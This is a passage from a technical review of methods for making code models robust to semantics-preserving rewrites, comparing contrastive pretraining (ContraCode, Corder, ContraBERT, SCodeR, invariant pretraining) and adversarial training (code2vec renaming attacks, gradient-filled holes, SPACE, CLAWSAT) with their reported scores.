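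*Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning for Code Retrieval and Summarization via Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (Bui, Yu and Jiang, 2021) presented a simpler design called Corder. It takes a batch of Java snippets and makes two copies of each, applying one randomly chosen rewrite to each copy. For each snippet, the copies of the other snippets in the batch serve as negatives. Corder has five rewrites: renaming variables, inserting unused statements, swapping independent statements, converting loops and turning a `switch` into a chain of ifs.

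ContraBERT continues the pretraining of CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT. Liu and colleagues trained on functions together with their comments and used nine operators to create positive examples, five for code and four for comments. One comment operator translates the text into German and back. One code operator deletes a line, so not every positive example is equivalent to the original program. The total loss is the usual loss for restoring hidden tokens plus half of the InfoNCE loss. Training took about two days on four V100 GPUs.

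| | ContraCode (2020) | Corder (2021) | ContraBERT (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training code | JavaScript | Java | six languages, with comments |
| Code transformations | 11, combined at random | 5, one per copy | 5, one per copy |
| Negatives | queue of over 100,000 | rest of the batch | queue of 65,536 |
| Temperature | a tuned constant | none, equivalent to 1 | 0.07 |
| Starting point | new encoder | new encoder | CodeBERT or GraphCodeBERT |

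### What the early encoders gained

Jain and colleagues tested ContraCode on 274 JavaScript programs that solve 33 problems from HackerRank. The encoder had to distinguish pairs of programs that solve the same problem from pairs that solve different problems, using only the cosine similarity between the two programs' vectors. An adversary then rewrote one program in each pair, choosing the most damaging of 4 or 16 sampled variants. The scores below are the percent chance that a matching pair gets a higher similarity than a non-matching one, so guessing would score 50.

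| Pretraining of the same small Transformer | Original programs | Worst of 4 | Worst of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 72.3 | 22.7 | 3.1 |
| Restoring hidden tokens | 74.0 | 25.8 | 4.5 |
| Contrastive | 75.7 | 65.0 | 58.3 |
| Both | 79.4 | 37.8 | 10.1 |

The gain in robust accuracy is very large, but the adversary used transformations that ContraCode had seen in training, so only the search for the worst combination was new. On code as people wrote it (the first column), contrastive pretraining did only 3.4 points better than an encoder with random weights. Recognising an automatic rewrite is evidently much easier than recognising that two people have solved the same problem in different ways.

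Combining the two objectives gave the best standard accuracy but lost most of the robustness. Jain and colleagues suggest that restoring tokens teaches the model useful but fragile features. However, dropping that objective hurt performance in Liu and colleagues' experiments. With the contrastive loss alone, ContraBERT scored 81.4 on POJ-104, compared with 84.3 for ordinary CodeBERT. After fine-tuning to translate Java into C#, it got 34.6% of functions exactly right, while CodeBERT got 59.0%. Writing code requires detailed knowledge of individual tokens, which the contrastive loss doesn't train the encoder to keep. This is a problem for work that adds contrastive losses to code generators, such as *Towards Better Code Understanding in Decoder-Only Models with Contrastive Learning* (2024) and *ShieldedCode* (2026).

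Liu and colleagues also ran a comparison that bears directly on the case for contrastive learning. They trained a version of each encoder on the same original and transformed data, but only to restore hidden tokens. These are the scores on the original test programs after fine-tuning:

| Encoder and task | Untreated | Exposure to variants only | With the contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, clone detection on POJ-104 (mean average precision) | 84.3 | 86.3 | 90.5 |
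| GraphCodeBERT, the same task | 85.2 | 87.6 | 90.1 |
| CodeBERT, vulnerability detection (accuracy) | 62.1 | 62.4 | 64.2 |
| GraphCodeBERT, the same task | 62.9 | 62.3 | 63.3 |

On clone detection, exposure alone accounted for a third of CodeBERT's gain and half of GraphCodeBERT's, and the contrastive loss accounted for the rest. On code search, the contrastive loss added only about half a point. These are all standard accuracies, though, and the renaming test, where results for the exposure-only encoders would have been most informative, did not include them.

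Jain and colleagues found a similar advantage on type inference, where a model predicts the types of variables in TypeScript. A Transformer reached 46.9% accuracy with contrastive pretraining, 45.7% without pretraining, and 40.9% when pretrained on the variants to restore tokens. Augmenting the labelled data without any pretraining lowered accuracy from 45.7% to 44.1%. This is weak evidence about training with variants, because the test's only augmentations were deleting lines and splitting words into tokens differently.

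Corder's results are strong, but they don't show how much of the gain came from the contrastive loss and how much from the data. A Transformer trained on about 4 million Java examples reached a mean average precision of 0.841 on a Java translation of POJ-104 with contrastive pretraining, compared with 0.693 when it was pretrained to restore tokens. Bui and colleagues did not train a version on the transformed programs without the contrastive loss, and they did not measure robust accuracy.

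The two teams came to nearly opposite findings about which transformations matter. For ContraBERT, renaming variables was indispensable. With all nine operators, CodeBERT kept 64.9% of its correct answers after eight renamings. Removing any operator other than variable renaming cost at most about 3 points, but removing that one brought the figure down to 29.1%. This is lower than the 40% or so that untreated CodeBERT kept, even though the training data still included renamed functions. (The percentages refer to different sets of initially correct programs, so the comparison with CodeBERT is rough.)

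Renaming was among the least useful rewrites for Corder. Bui and colleagues pretrained a Transformer on one rewrite at a time and fine-tuned it to find code from a text description. On reduced training sets, its mean reciprocal rank was 0.286 with renaming and about 0.40 to 0.42 with each of the other rewrites. On the full data, the model scored 0.651 without pretraining, lower with any single rewrite, and 0.728 with all five together.

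The disagreement probably comes from differences between the tests. Liu and colleagues' test consisted of renaming variables, so training an encoder to ignore names prepared it directly for the test. In searches with a text description, names such as `hosts` often share words with the query, so an encoder that has learned to ignore names is at a disadvantage.

### Are transformed copies too much alike?

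Li, Guo and colleagues (2022) argue in *Soft-Labeled Contrastive Pre-training for Function-level Code Representation* that automatically generated variants are poor positives because they keep nearly all of the original's structure. A sorting function with its variables renamed still has the same two nested loops with a condition inside, so an encoder can match the pair by structure without learning anything about sorting.

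`ping_all` has an even simpler shortcut. Its renamed, while-loop and dead-code versions all contain the text `"ping -c 1 "`, so an encoder could match them by that string alone. Any feature that survives the rewrites and is missing from the negatives can lower the InfoNCE loss. Combining several rewrites in one variant removes some of these features, but string literals survive all of Corder's transformations. Better negatives can also help. *Towards Learning (Dis)-Similarity of Source Code from Program Contrasts* (2021) uses near-copies with an injected bug as negatives.

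Li and colleagues' alternative, SCodeR, uses two other kinds of pair, neither of which the encoder can match by a shared outline. The first is a function and its comment. For the second, they cut a piece such as an if-statement out of the syntax tree and pair it with the remaining code, so the encoder has to match each piece to its gap.

The negatives can also be wrong, because public code is full of duplicates and two programmers may have written the same function independently. InfoNCE pushes all of these apart. SCodeR therefore trains a second model that reads both items together and estimates how closely they are related, and the encoder learns from those estimates. In one example with the comment "Compute Mean Value", the function that belonged to the comment got a weight of 0.53, a different function that also computed an average got 0.47, and a sorting function got 0.0003. *CoRNStack*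 (2024) addresses the same problem in training data for code search by filtering out likely false negatives before training.

Li and colleagues compared transformed pairs with pairs cut from the syntax tree on code search in six languages, starting from the encoder UniXcoder. Adding transformed pairs raised its average mean reciprocal rank from 74.4 to 74.6, while syntax-tree pairs raised it to 75.4. Adding comments and soft labels as well raised it to 76.8. The syntax-tree pairs therefore seem better for code search, at least compared with Li and colleagues' own version of the transformations, which used only renaming and dead code.

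The result is much weaker evidence about invariance. SCodeR's pairs don't teach an encoder that a for-loop and a while-loop can be equivalent, and the ablation used ordinary code. The full method scored 45.5 on AdvTest, a Python search benchmark that replaces the names of functions and variables with standard ones, while UniXcoder scored 41.3. That 4.2-point gain is larger than the 2.2-point gain on ordinary Python code, which suggests that the method depends less on names, but AdvTest doesn't test the other transformation families.

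Shi and colleagues make a positive by hiding 15% of a program's tokens or replacing them with their types, such as "identifier" or "operator", so the positive is no longer an equivalent program. This works for any language without rewrite rules, and it improved UniXcoder's code-search score by a relative 5.9%. However, it trains an encoder to tolerate missing information, which is a weaker ability than recognising a rewrite.

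### Invariant pretraining

The most thorough test of contrastive learning against rewritten code is He and colleagues' paper from August 2026, *Invariant Pretraining*. It has six rewrites:

- give every variable a random name
- turn while-loops into for-loops
- turn for-loops into while-loops
- change `x++` to `x += 1`
- change `x += 1` to `x = x + 1`
- negate the condition of an if-statement and swap its branches

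He and colleagues apply only the first and the last two transformations to Python. They avoid the problem with `continue` by leaving loops that contain it unchanged, but their Python tool rewrites every `+=`, including the cases on lists where this is unsafe. They expect these cases to be rare but have not counted them.

He and colleagues continued pretraining CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and both versions of ContraBERT on Java and Python functions without comments. The loss combines restoring hidden tokens, in both originals and variants, with the multi-positive contrastive loss. Each function gets an identifier computed from its original text, and all programs with the same identifier count as positives for each other. If a function occurs in two of a batch's pairs, each of its four programs has three positives. This would seldom happen by chance in a large shuffled corpus, but they want each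 anchor to have both easy and hard positives in the same batch. The easy positives are the same program with different tokens hidden. If two people write the same function differently, their versions get different identifiers and are still wrongly treated as negatives.

Each training variant contains one kind of rewrite, while each test program has undergone every kind that applies to its language. Training therefore covers the individual rewrites but not their combinations. He and colleagues fine-tuned every encoder for clone detection on POJ-104 and three parts of CodeNet, a collection of solutions to programming problems. The table gives mean average precision on the transformed programs, before and after invariant pretraining.

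| Encoder | Java250 | Python800 | C++1400 | POJ-104 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 51.16 → 59.27 | 62.17 → 70.55 | 25.59 → 31.43 | 55.96 → 62.03 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 53.52 → 62.30 | 65.89 → 73.91 | 30.26 → 33.68 | 58.63 → 67.32 |
| ContraBERT (from CodeBERT) | 49.64 → 60.68 | 63.41 → 74.34 | 27.09 → 32.07 | 62.76 → 63.53 |
| ContraBERT (from GraphCodeBERT) | 53.79 → 62.24 | 65.98 → 74.60 | 29.11 → 33.10 | 64.20 → 68.63 |

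Every encoder improved on every dataset, with a median gain of 8.07 points. On a second task, identifying which problem a program solves, the median gain was 3.56 points. He and colleagues treat one gain, 19.16 points for CodeBERT on Python, as an outlier because it is so far above the others.

Invariant pretraining recovered a median of only 29.6% of the performance lost when programs were transformed on clone detection, and 8.7% on classification. CodeBERT, for example, correctly classified 98.5% of the original POJ-104 programs but only 51.0% of the transformed ones. Invariant pretraining raised the latter figure to 53.7%.

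The left-hand figures in the table are also an independent check on ContraBERT. On POJ-104, where Liu and colleagues had tested it, ContraBERT clearly beat the encoders it was built from. On the three CodeNet datasets, it scored between 1.5 points below and 1.5 points above them. Part of the reason may be that its training never included loop conversions or swapped branches. Its training also used names from real code for renaming, whereas He and colleagues use random strings.

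He and colleagues don't break the results down by rewrite, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty comes from names. The two loop conversions undo each other, so applying both in turn leaves most loops in the same form. Only the random names differ unpredictably between programs, so renaming may well cause much of the drop.

### Where the gain comes from

CodeBERT gained 8.11 points on transformed Java programs, but it also gained 5.16 on the originals, rising from 77.28 to 82.44. Much of the improvement therefore came from better clone detection in general. The gap between original and transformed programs shrank by only 2.95 points, from 26.12 to 23.17.

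However, the encoders did become more invariant. The gap between accuracy on original code and robust accuracy narrowed in all 16 combinations of encoder and dataset, by between 1.1 and 10.6 points. The median narrowing was 4.4 points, a little over half the median gain in robust accuracy. The two ContraBERT encoders stood out on Java and Python, where their gaps narrowed by 7 to 11 points.

He and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to the contrastive loss. To test this, they trained CodeBERT on the same originals and variants with only the token-restoring loss. On transformed Java programs this version already reached 56.12. Its results allow a split of CodeBERT's gain, in points of robust accuracy:

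| Test set | Total gain | Gain without the contrastive loss | Added by the contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java250 | 8.11 | 4.96 | 3.15 |
| Python800 | 8.38 | 6.10 | 2.28 |
| C++1400 | 5.84 | 2.88 | 2.96 |
| POJ-104 | 6.07 | 1.55 | 4.52 |

Removing the contrastive loss hurt performance more than removing any other component that He and colleagues tested, but on Java and Python most of the gain remained without it. It mattered more on the two C and C++ datasets. On the original POJ-104 programs, exposure alone lowered CodeBERT's score from 85.47 to 83.87, while the full method raised it to 88.81.

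The third column probably also overstates the effect of exposure to variants. CodeBERT received extra training on Java and Python code along with the variants, and no version received extra training on originals alone. Some of the gain on original code may therefore come from the extra training rather than from equivalent programs.

Removing the easy positives, which are identical programs with different hidden tokens, lowered scores by 0.3 to 1.4 points on three of the transformed datasets and raised the score on POJ-104 by 0.4. Adding comments to the training data changed scores by less than a point on average. These figures come from a single run per configuration, and He and colleagues advise caution about differences of a point or less.

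In the abstract, He and colleagues credit the *multi-positive* loss in particular, but they never tested this claim directly by training an encoder with ordinary InfoNCE on the same data. The argument that InfoNCE pushes variants apart is sound, as the `ping_all` example shows, but how much harm this does in practice has not been measured.

He and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare invariant pretraining with adding the same variants to the fine-tuning data, which takes less compute. Invariant pretraining takes about 20 hours on four H100 graphics processors, or 80 GPU-hours per encoder. That is modest for an encoder that will serve many tasks, but for a single task, augmentation during fine-tuning might work just as well.

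### From Java and Python to C++

Invariant pretraining used no C or C++ programs, yet robust accuracy rose on both datasets in those languages. On C++1400, the gains were 3.4 to 5.8 points for clone detection and 1.1 to 3.8 for classification. He and colleagues attribute the improvement to structures that the languages share, and to keywords and operators that the encoders tokenize the same way.

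He and colleagues also state that the original pretraining data for CodeBERT and its relatives included C and C++. But Liu and colleagues list the languages in that corpus as Java, Python, Ruby, Go, PHP and JavaScript. If that list is right, the encoders were trained on C++ only during fine-tuning, on untransformed programs, and the transfer is more impressive than He and colleagues suggest.

However, an encoder trained on Java should transfer easily to C++, because counting loops, `x++` and two-branch if-statements look almost the same in both languages. The result is evidence of transfer to a new language with familiar rewrites, but it doesn't show what would happen in a language such as Haskell, which has no such loops.

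### Why CodeSage did so badly

The clone-detection tests by He and colleagues also include CodeSage, a contrastively trained encoder with 1.3 billion parameters, about ten times as many as CodeBERT. It did worse on rewritten code than any other model tested. Rewriting the programs lowered its score from 72.43 to 25.92 on Java and from 61.11 to 25.89 on Python. Untreated CodeBERT scored 51.16 on the same rewritten Java programs and 62.17 on the Python ones.

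The explanation may lie partly in the pairs. Zhang, Ahmad and colleagues (2024), in *CodeSage*, trained the model in two stages. According to the *CodeSage* project page, the first stage restores hidden tokens and the original names of identifiers, and the second applies a contrastive loss to pairs of text and code. That loss pulls a function towards a description of it. The encoder never gets two versions of the same function as a positive pair, so it has no direct reason to ignore the difference between them. (He and colleagues cite CodeSage as evidence that contrasting *transformed* code works, which doesn't fit this description.)

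But CodeSage also scored lower than CodeBERT on the original programs in all four datasets, by more than 22 points on Python. This is surprising given its size and the project page's report that it beats OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large at finding similar code. Zhang and colleagues warn in the documentation that every input needs an end-of-sequence token for good performance. He and colleagues do not report whether they added one, and they list the same fine-tuning settings for all models. A mistake in the set-up could explain some of CodeSage's collapse, but only repeating the test with the token would show how much.

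## Training on the variants that fool the model most

The methods so far pick their training variants without regard to which ones the model gets wrong, and most variants are easy. Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, tested code2vec, a network that predicts a Java method's name from its body. They took methods that it named correctly and renamed one variable in each. When the new names were drawn at random from its vocabulary, code2vec still named 34% of the methods correctly. When the new names were found by search, in the same number of tries, it named only 6% correctly. A second network, which fills in a missing variable in C# code, looked almost invariant under random renaming, keeping 96% of its correct answers, but it kept only 58% under searched renaming.

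Training on random variants can miss the few that fool the model. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 possible names for `hosts` make a vulnerability detector classify `ping_all` as safe. If training draws one new name at random on each of 20 passes through the data, there is only about a 10% chance that training will include any of the five. Adversarial training searches for such names and trains the model on what it finds.

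### The min-max objective

Adversarial training replaces the sum over variants in the augmented loss with the largest penalty that any variant can produce:

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{T \in \mathcal{T}_k} \; \ell\big(f(T(x_i)), y_i\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{T}_k$ contains every sequence of $k$ allowed rewrites, with every choice of new names. The inner maximum is the adversary's search, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. A small maximum guarantees a small loss on every variant, which a low average does not. This guarantee covers only the training programs and the rewrites in $\mathcal{T}_k$, and it holds only if the search finds the worst variant.

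Ramakrishnan and colleagues took this objective from work on image classifiers, where the search is much easier. An attacker can brighten or darken each pixel slightly in whichever direction raises the loss, but can't make a similarly small change to a name like `hosts`. Trying every combination of names is also impractical, since with a vocabulary of 15,000 tokens, the two variables in `ping_all` allow about 225 million. Structural rewrites, such as turning a for-loop into a while-loop, have no gradient to follow.

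They also prove that the general problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. The proof uses a specially built transformation and extremely long sequences of rewrites, so we can infer little from it about how hard it is to find one bad variable name.

### How a gradient picks a name

The first layer of a network turns each name into a vector, its embedding. Let $e_a$ be the embedding of the current name, $e_b$ that of a possible replacement, and $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding. The replacement then changes the loss by approximately

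$$(e_b - e_a)\cdot g.$$

A single backward pass through the network gives $g$, which is used to score every name in the vocabulary. In a made-up example where each embedding has two numbers, suppose `hosts` is at (1, 0) and $g$ is (−0.5, 2). Renaming `hosts` to `v0`, at (0.9, 0.1), should raise the loss by 0.25. Renaming it to `sanitized`, at (0.2, 1), should raise it by 2.4, so the search tries `sanitized` first.

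The estimate is reliable only for small changes, and replacing one name with another can be a large change. Yefet and colleagues therefore run the model on the most promising candidates to check whether its answer changes. If it doesn't, they compute a new gradient and try again. For code2vec they kept the two best names in each of two rounds.

The same attack can steer a model towards a particular wrong answer. Code2vec correctly predicted the name `sort` for one sorting method with 98.5% confidence. Renaming the variable `array` to `ttypes` made it predict `contains` with 99.97% confidence. Adding an unused variable called `upperhexdigits` to the original made it predict `escape` with 100% confidence.

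### Defending code2vec

Yefet and colleagues compared several defences. In the table below, the F1 column covers only methods that the original, undefended model named correctly, so that model scores 100. The other columns give the percentage of correct answers that stayed correct after a search for a variable name that would make the model wrong. The search either renamed an existing variable or chose the name of one in an added line of dead code.

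| Defence | F1 without attack | Survived renaming | Survived dead code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 6.0 | 22.8 |
| Hide variable names at test time only | 80.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Train and test without variable names | 90.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Outlier detection | 97.9 | 74.4 | 96.7 |
| Adversarial training | 95.0 | 68.8 | 99.3 |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 85.1 | 13.6 | 31.1 |

Removing the names makes both attacks impossible, but it costs about 10 points of F1 even when the model trains without them.

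Outlier detection needs no retraining. It finds the variable name whose vector is furthest from the average vector of the other names in the program, and replaces that name with a placeholder if the distance is above a threshold. It beat adversarial training on F1 and on robustness to renaming, but it was tested against an attacker who could see the model but not the outlier detector. An attacker who knew about the detector could look for damaging names that fit in with the rest of the code.

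Adversarial training searches for a variant of each program that fools the model, and adds the loss on that variant to the loss on the original throughout training. Adversarial fine-tuning trains the model normally and then makes one pass over adversarial variants alone. It performed poorly, which surprised Yefet and colleagues. The single pass may fix the model's current weak points while creating new ones, which the next search then finds. Leaving out the original programs may also explain part of the lost accuracy.

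None of these defences trains on random renamings, so the comparison shows that adversarial training works but not how much of the benefit comes from the search.

### Programs with holes

Ramakrishnan and colleagues made that comparison in 2020, in a paper whose published version of 2022 lists Henkel first. (Parallel work by Bielik and Vechev combined adversarial training with pruning of the syntax tree.) They split the search into two parts. The adversary first applies a rewrite but leaves a hole wherever the rewrite needs a new name or string:

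```python
def ping_all(□):
    for i in range(len(□)):
        os.system("ping -c 1 " + □[i])
```

It then fills the hole using gradients, does the same for every other available rewrite, and keeps the version with the highest loss. An adversary that may apply $k$ rewrites tries sequences of length $k$ in the same way.

The eight rewrites are renaming a local variable, renaming a parameter, renaming a field, adding dead code, adding a print statement, wrapping the body in a try/catch block, replacing `true` or `false` with a comparison of two strings, and unrolling a while-loop by one step. All except loop unrolling leave a hole to be filled in.

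The task was to predict a method's name from its body, on two Java and two Python datasets with 150,000 training programs each. Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained each network in four ways:

- Normal training uses only the original programs.
- Augmentation adds one copy of each program, changed by a randomly chosen rewrite.
- Random-parameter training picks the most damaging of the eight rewrites but fills its hole at random.
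- Gradient-chosen training picks the most damaging rewrite and fills its hole using gradients.

The last two fall well short of the formula, because a full search was too slow. Training used only single rewrites, each chosen as the worst for a whole batch of programs. The holes were refilled only every one or two epochs (full passes through the data). The original programs kept 40% of the weight in the loss to protect standard accuracy.

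Here are the average F1 scores over the four datasets. Both attacks fill holes using gradients.

| Network and training | Original programs | Worst single rewrite | Worst of ten five-step sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| seq2seq, normal | 33.3 | 19.7 | 12.1 |
| seq2seq, augmentation | 33.7 | 23.5 | 18.2 |
| seq2seq, random-parameter | 39.1 | 30.2 | 25.1 |
| seq2seq, gradient-chosen | 39.1 | 33.5 | 29.7 |
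| code2seq, normal | 39.4 | 22.2 | 15.4 |
| code2seq, augmentation | 39.6 | 22.1 | 15.0 |
| code2seq, random-parameter | 40.0 | 25.2 | 19.9 |
| code2seq, gradient-chosen | 40.4 | 28.1 | 23.8 |

For seq2seq, which processes a program as a sequence of tokens, training on gradient-chosen variants raised robust accuracy by nearly 14 points. This gain is just over 100% of the drop that the attack caused in the original model, yet the attack still lowers the new model's accuracy by 5.6 points. Both are possible because standard accuracy also rose by almost 6 points.

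That rise complicates the comparison with augmentation. Random-parameter training beat augmentation by 6.7 points on attacked programs, but also by 5.4 points on the originals, so it narrowed the gap between original and attacked scores by only 1.3 points. It may simply have been a better form of augmentation, since it put new tokens in the holes after every epoch instead of adding a single extra copy of each program. Training with gradient-chosen tokens added another 3.3 points on attacked programs with no change on the originals, which is the clearest evidence that the search itself makes a model more robust.

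### Why code2seq gained less

Code2seq started with better standard accuracy than seq2seq, but its robust accuracy rose by only 5.9 points. It processes a program as a sample of paths through the syntax tree. Each path runs from one leaf up to a shared ancestor and down to another leaf, for example from `hosts` in the loop header of `ping_all` to `hosts` in the body. If an attacker renames `hosts`, every path that starts or ends at one of its occurrences changes. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest that code2seq is especially vulnerable because one rewrite can alter many of its inputs at once, but they did not test this explanation.

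Two other things account for some of the difference between seq2seq and code2seq. Much of seq2seq's gain on attacked programs came with a gain on the original programs, where code2seq hardly improved. The gap between accuracy on original and attacked programs narrowed by 8.1 points for seq2seq and 4.9 for code2seq, so the two networks are closer by that measure. Training also refilled the holes for code2seq only every second epoch, so code2seq spent more time on names chosen to fool an earlier version of the model.

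### Training on one rewrite, testing on five

Training against single rewrites protected the model against longer sequences of rewrites. On one Java dataset, five rewrites lowered the normally trained seq2seq model's score from 32.3 to 9.8, while the score of the version trained on gradient-chosen single rewrites fell from 37.8 to 29.7. This matters a great deal for how much computation training needs, because eight rewrites give 32,768 possible sequences of length five.

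The five-step test overestimates the model's worst-case score because the adversary tried only ten sequences per program. With 50 sequences, the score fell from 29.7 to 27.4, although most of that drop came from the first 20 extra sequences. The sequences are also new combinations of the same eight rewrites used in training, so the result doesn't show that the model is protected against an unseen family of rewrites.

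### Hiding names at random

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Code Comment Generation* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies networks that write comments describing code. Renaming identifiers can change which comment is correct, even when the code behaves the same. In the paper's example, a function `avg_velocity` divides `distance` by `time`. If the names become `density`, `mass` and `volume`, the calculation is the same but the function needs a different comment. The paper's attack, ACCENT, therefore considers only the five names closest in meaning to the original and uses the one that damages the generated comment most.

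Masked training, the method that goes with ACCENT, hides a fixed number of identifiers in each program, chosen at random rather than by search, and combines the loss on this masked copy with the loss on the original. It mostly outperformed the "augmentation" method, which retrains the network on the original programs plus adversarial examples found by search.

On Java, an attack that renamed at most two identifiers lowered a Transformer's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human-written comment, from 44.6 to 13.2. Augmentation with adversarial examples raised the score on attacked programs to 18.1 but lowered the score on original programs to 34.1. Masked training raised the score on attacked programs to 40.1 and left the score on original programs almost unchanged at 44.8. Across five networks and two languages, masked training did better than augmentation on attacked programs in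 nine of ten cases, by a median of 3.5 points. The exception was the CSCG network on Python, where masked training did 3.3 points worse.

Some of these figures may be misleading. After augmentation, one network scored 15.6 on the original Python programs, less than half its score without augmentation, which looks more like a failed training run than a side effect of making the network robust. Its score under attack was slightly higher, at 15.8. An attack aimed at the retrained network should rarely raise its score, so Zhou and colleagues may have reused examples they had found against the original network. If so, the results don't show how well masked training works against examples found by attacking the retrained network.

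### Moving the embedding instead of changing the name

Another way to avoid the discrete search is to change the identifiers' embeddings instead of the program text. Li, Wu and Zhao (2022), in *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Comprehension*, argue that Ramakrishnan and colleagues' method is too complicated to be practical. Their method, SPACE, adds a vector $\delta$ of limited size to the embedding of each identifier and uses several gradient steps to find the $\delta$ that raises the loss most. This is the kind of continuous search that works for images.

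SPACE adds the same $\delta$ to an identifier's vector at every occurrence, so the occurrences still match, and it leaves keywords such as `if` unchanged. The shifted vectors usually don't correspond to any real name, so the model trains on inputs that no programmer could write. The hope is that this also protects the model from real names that have nearby vectors and would otherwise fool it.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT to find defective functions, and measured accuracy on the original test programs:

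| Training | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 62.1 | 64.1 |
| Augmentation | 63.3 | 63.5 |
| Searched shifts on all tokens | 64.9 | 64.5 |
| Random shifts on identifiers | 64.6 | 65.1 |
| SPACE | 66.0 | 66.1 |

SPACE beat augmentation by about 2.7 points on both CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT. Random shifts of identifiers accounted for roughly half of that gain on CodeBERT and more than half on GraphCodeBERT. The search added another 1.4 points on CodeBERT and 1.0 on GraphCodeBERT.

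These are standard accuracies, but the code search results give some evidence of robustness. SPACE raised the two encoders' mean reciprocal rank by 5.4 and 6.1 points on AdvTest, the benchmark with standardised names, but by only 1.1 and 1.4 on ordinary Python code. Li and colleagues also report that SPACE cut the success rate of ALERT, an attack that searches for natural-looking names, by over 10%.

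### Adversarial pairs for contrastive learning

*CLAWSAT* (Jia, Srikant and colleagues, 2022) added the search to contrastive learning. Its pretraining method starts from ContraCode's random variants and adds a third version of each program, using the search to pick the tokens that move the program's vector furthest from the original's. The encoder then learns to give all three versions similar vectors.

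Most of the benefit disappeared during fine-tuning. When Jia and colleagues froze the encoder and trained only the layers on top, adversarial pairs raised robust F1 for summarising Python from 15.5 to 19.1. When they fine-tuned the whole model, F1 was 30.0 with adversarial pairs and 29.0 with ContraCode.

They therefore changed the fine-tuning as well. Ordinary adversarial training, which searches for new variants at every batch, kept lowering standard accuracy. In their staggered version, the model makes a full pass over the original programs before the search produces adversarial variants for another pass. The table gives standard and robust F1.

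| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Python summaries | Java summaries |
|---|---|---|
| None, normal | 33.3 / 26.2 | 38.4 / 29.9 |
| None, adversarial | 33.0 / 32.2 | 37.8 / 34.9 |
| ContraCode, normal | 36.3 / 29.0 | 41.4 / 33.0 |
| ContraCode, staggered | 41.0 / 39.8 | 41.3 / 38.1 |
| Adversarial pairs, adversarial | 33.0 / 32.7 | 38.9 / 36.1 |
| Adversarial pairs, staggered (CLAWSAT) | 42.1 / 40.7 | 41.8 / 38.8 |

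CLAWSAT's robust F1 on Python is 11.7 points above ContraCode's, but the staggered schedule alone accounts for 10.8 of those points. On Java, it accounts for 5.1 of the 5.8 points. The adversarial pairs in pretraining add less than a point in either language. CLAWSAT's total advantage in robust F1 is 2.4 points on code completion and 0.4 points on clone detection.

Jia and colleagues didn't compare CLAWSAT with plain augmentation. Their closest comparison was with ContraCode, which uses random variants. They also didn't test the staggered schedule with random variants. The model makes two passes over labelled programs in each epoch instead of one, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training.

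### What the search adds, and what it costs

Ramakrishnan and colleagues' last two training methods differ only in how they fill the holes, so comparing them gives the cleanest measure of what gradients add. Against an attacker who also used gradients, the gradient-based method was better by 3.3 points for seq2seq and 2.9 for code2seq. When the attacker filled the holes at random, the advantage shrank to 0.5 and 0.8 points. Gradient search is therefore useful mainly when someone deliberately chooses names to fool the model, as a malware author might. For ordinary differences in coding style, varied random rewrites seem to provide nearly all the benefit.

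Most attackers can't see a model's gradients, so how realistic such an attack is depends partly on whether names found for one model also fool another. Yefet and colleagues found no significant evidence that they do, but in Zhou and colleagues' tests, renamings chosen against a Transformer lowered another network's BLEU score on Java from 35.5 to 15.8. This attack can also rename the method itself, however, and comment generators probably all rely on that name, so the drop may be due more to this shared weakness than to a successful search for names.

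Yefet and colleagues report that adversarial training took about three times as long as normal training. This is roughly the expected increase, since the network has to process the original program, compute a gradient to find the name, and then process the variant. SPACE needs one forward and backward pass for each step of its search, although it uses the same passes to update the model. Masked training only has to process the masked copy in addition to the original.

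The search through structural rewrites is slower still. For code2seq, Ramakrishnan and colleagues needed 10 minutes to generate ten rewritten versions of each of 20,000 test programs and another two hours to fill the holes. At that speed, filling the holes once in eight versions of each of 150,000 training programs would take around 12 hours, and code2seq's schedule calls for about ten rounds of this. This estimate is rough because the timings are for five-step sequences. The full datasets had between 400,000 and 700,000 training programs each, and they used only part of each one because experiments on the full sets required too much computation.

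### Tests on newer models

These results all date from 2019 to 2022 and come from networks far less capable than today's code generators. Published tests of search-based training on current large models seem to be rare. Tripling the training time matters little for code2vec but is very expensive for a model with billions of parameters. Yang and colleagues concluded from their survey that the field needs more efficient and scalable ways to train for robustness.

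Recent work mostly applies fixed or automatic rewrites. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) tested encoders on four structural rewrites, including negated conditions and converted loops. UniXcoder's performance fell by only 0.1% on average, which the paper attributes to contrastive learning in pretraining. But none of the four rewrites involves choosing a name, so the test omits the kind of change that harmed code2vec most. *SemRep* (2026) trains a code-editing model explicitly on semantics-preserving transformations and, following *ReCode*, tests it with altered comments, syntax and formatting.

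The term "adversarial training" is now also used more loosely. The 2025 survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* uses it for adding automatically obfuscated malicious code to the training set, so that a model learns to recognise disguised harmful requests. These examples are meant to be deceptive, but they may not be the hardest ones a search could find for the current model. The survey warns that such training can make a model worse on ordinary code and still leave it open to new kinds of disguise, unless the rewriting tools are correct and their output is varied.

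## Removing surface variation by other means

Augmentation, contrastive learning and adversarial training all train a model on examples of variants, and critics doubt that any number of examples can be enough. A function with ten statements that don't depend on each other has 3,628,800 orderings. Dead code makes the number of variants infinite, because a programmer can always insert one more unused line. In *Adversarial Robustness for Code*, Bielik and Vechev (2020) tried 20 modifications of each example on every pass through the training data, a tiny sample of what an attacker could write.

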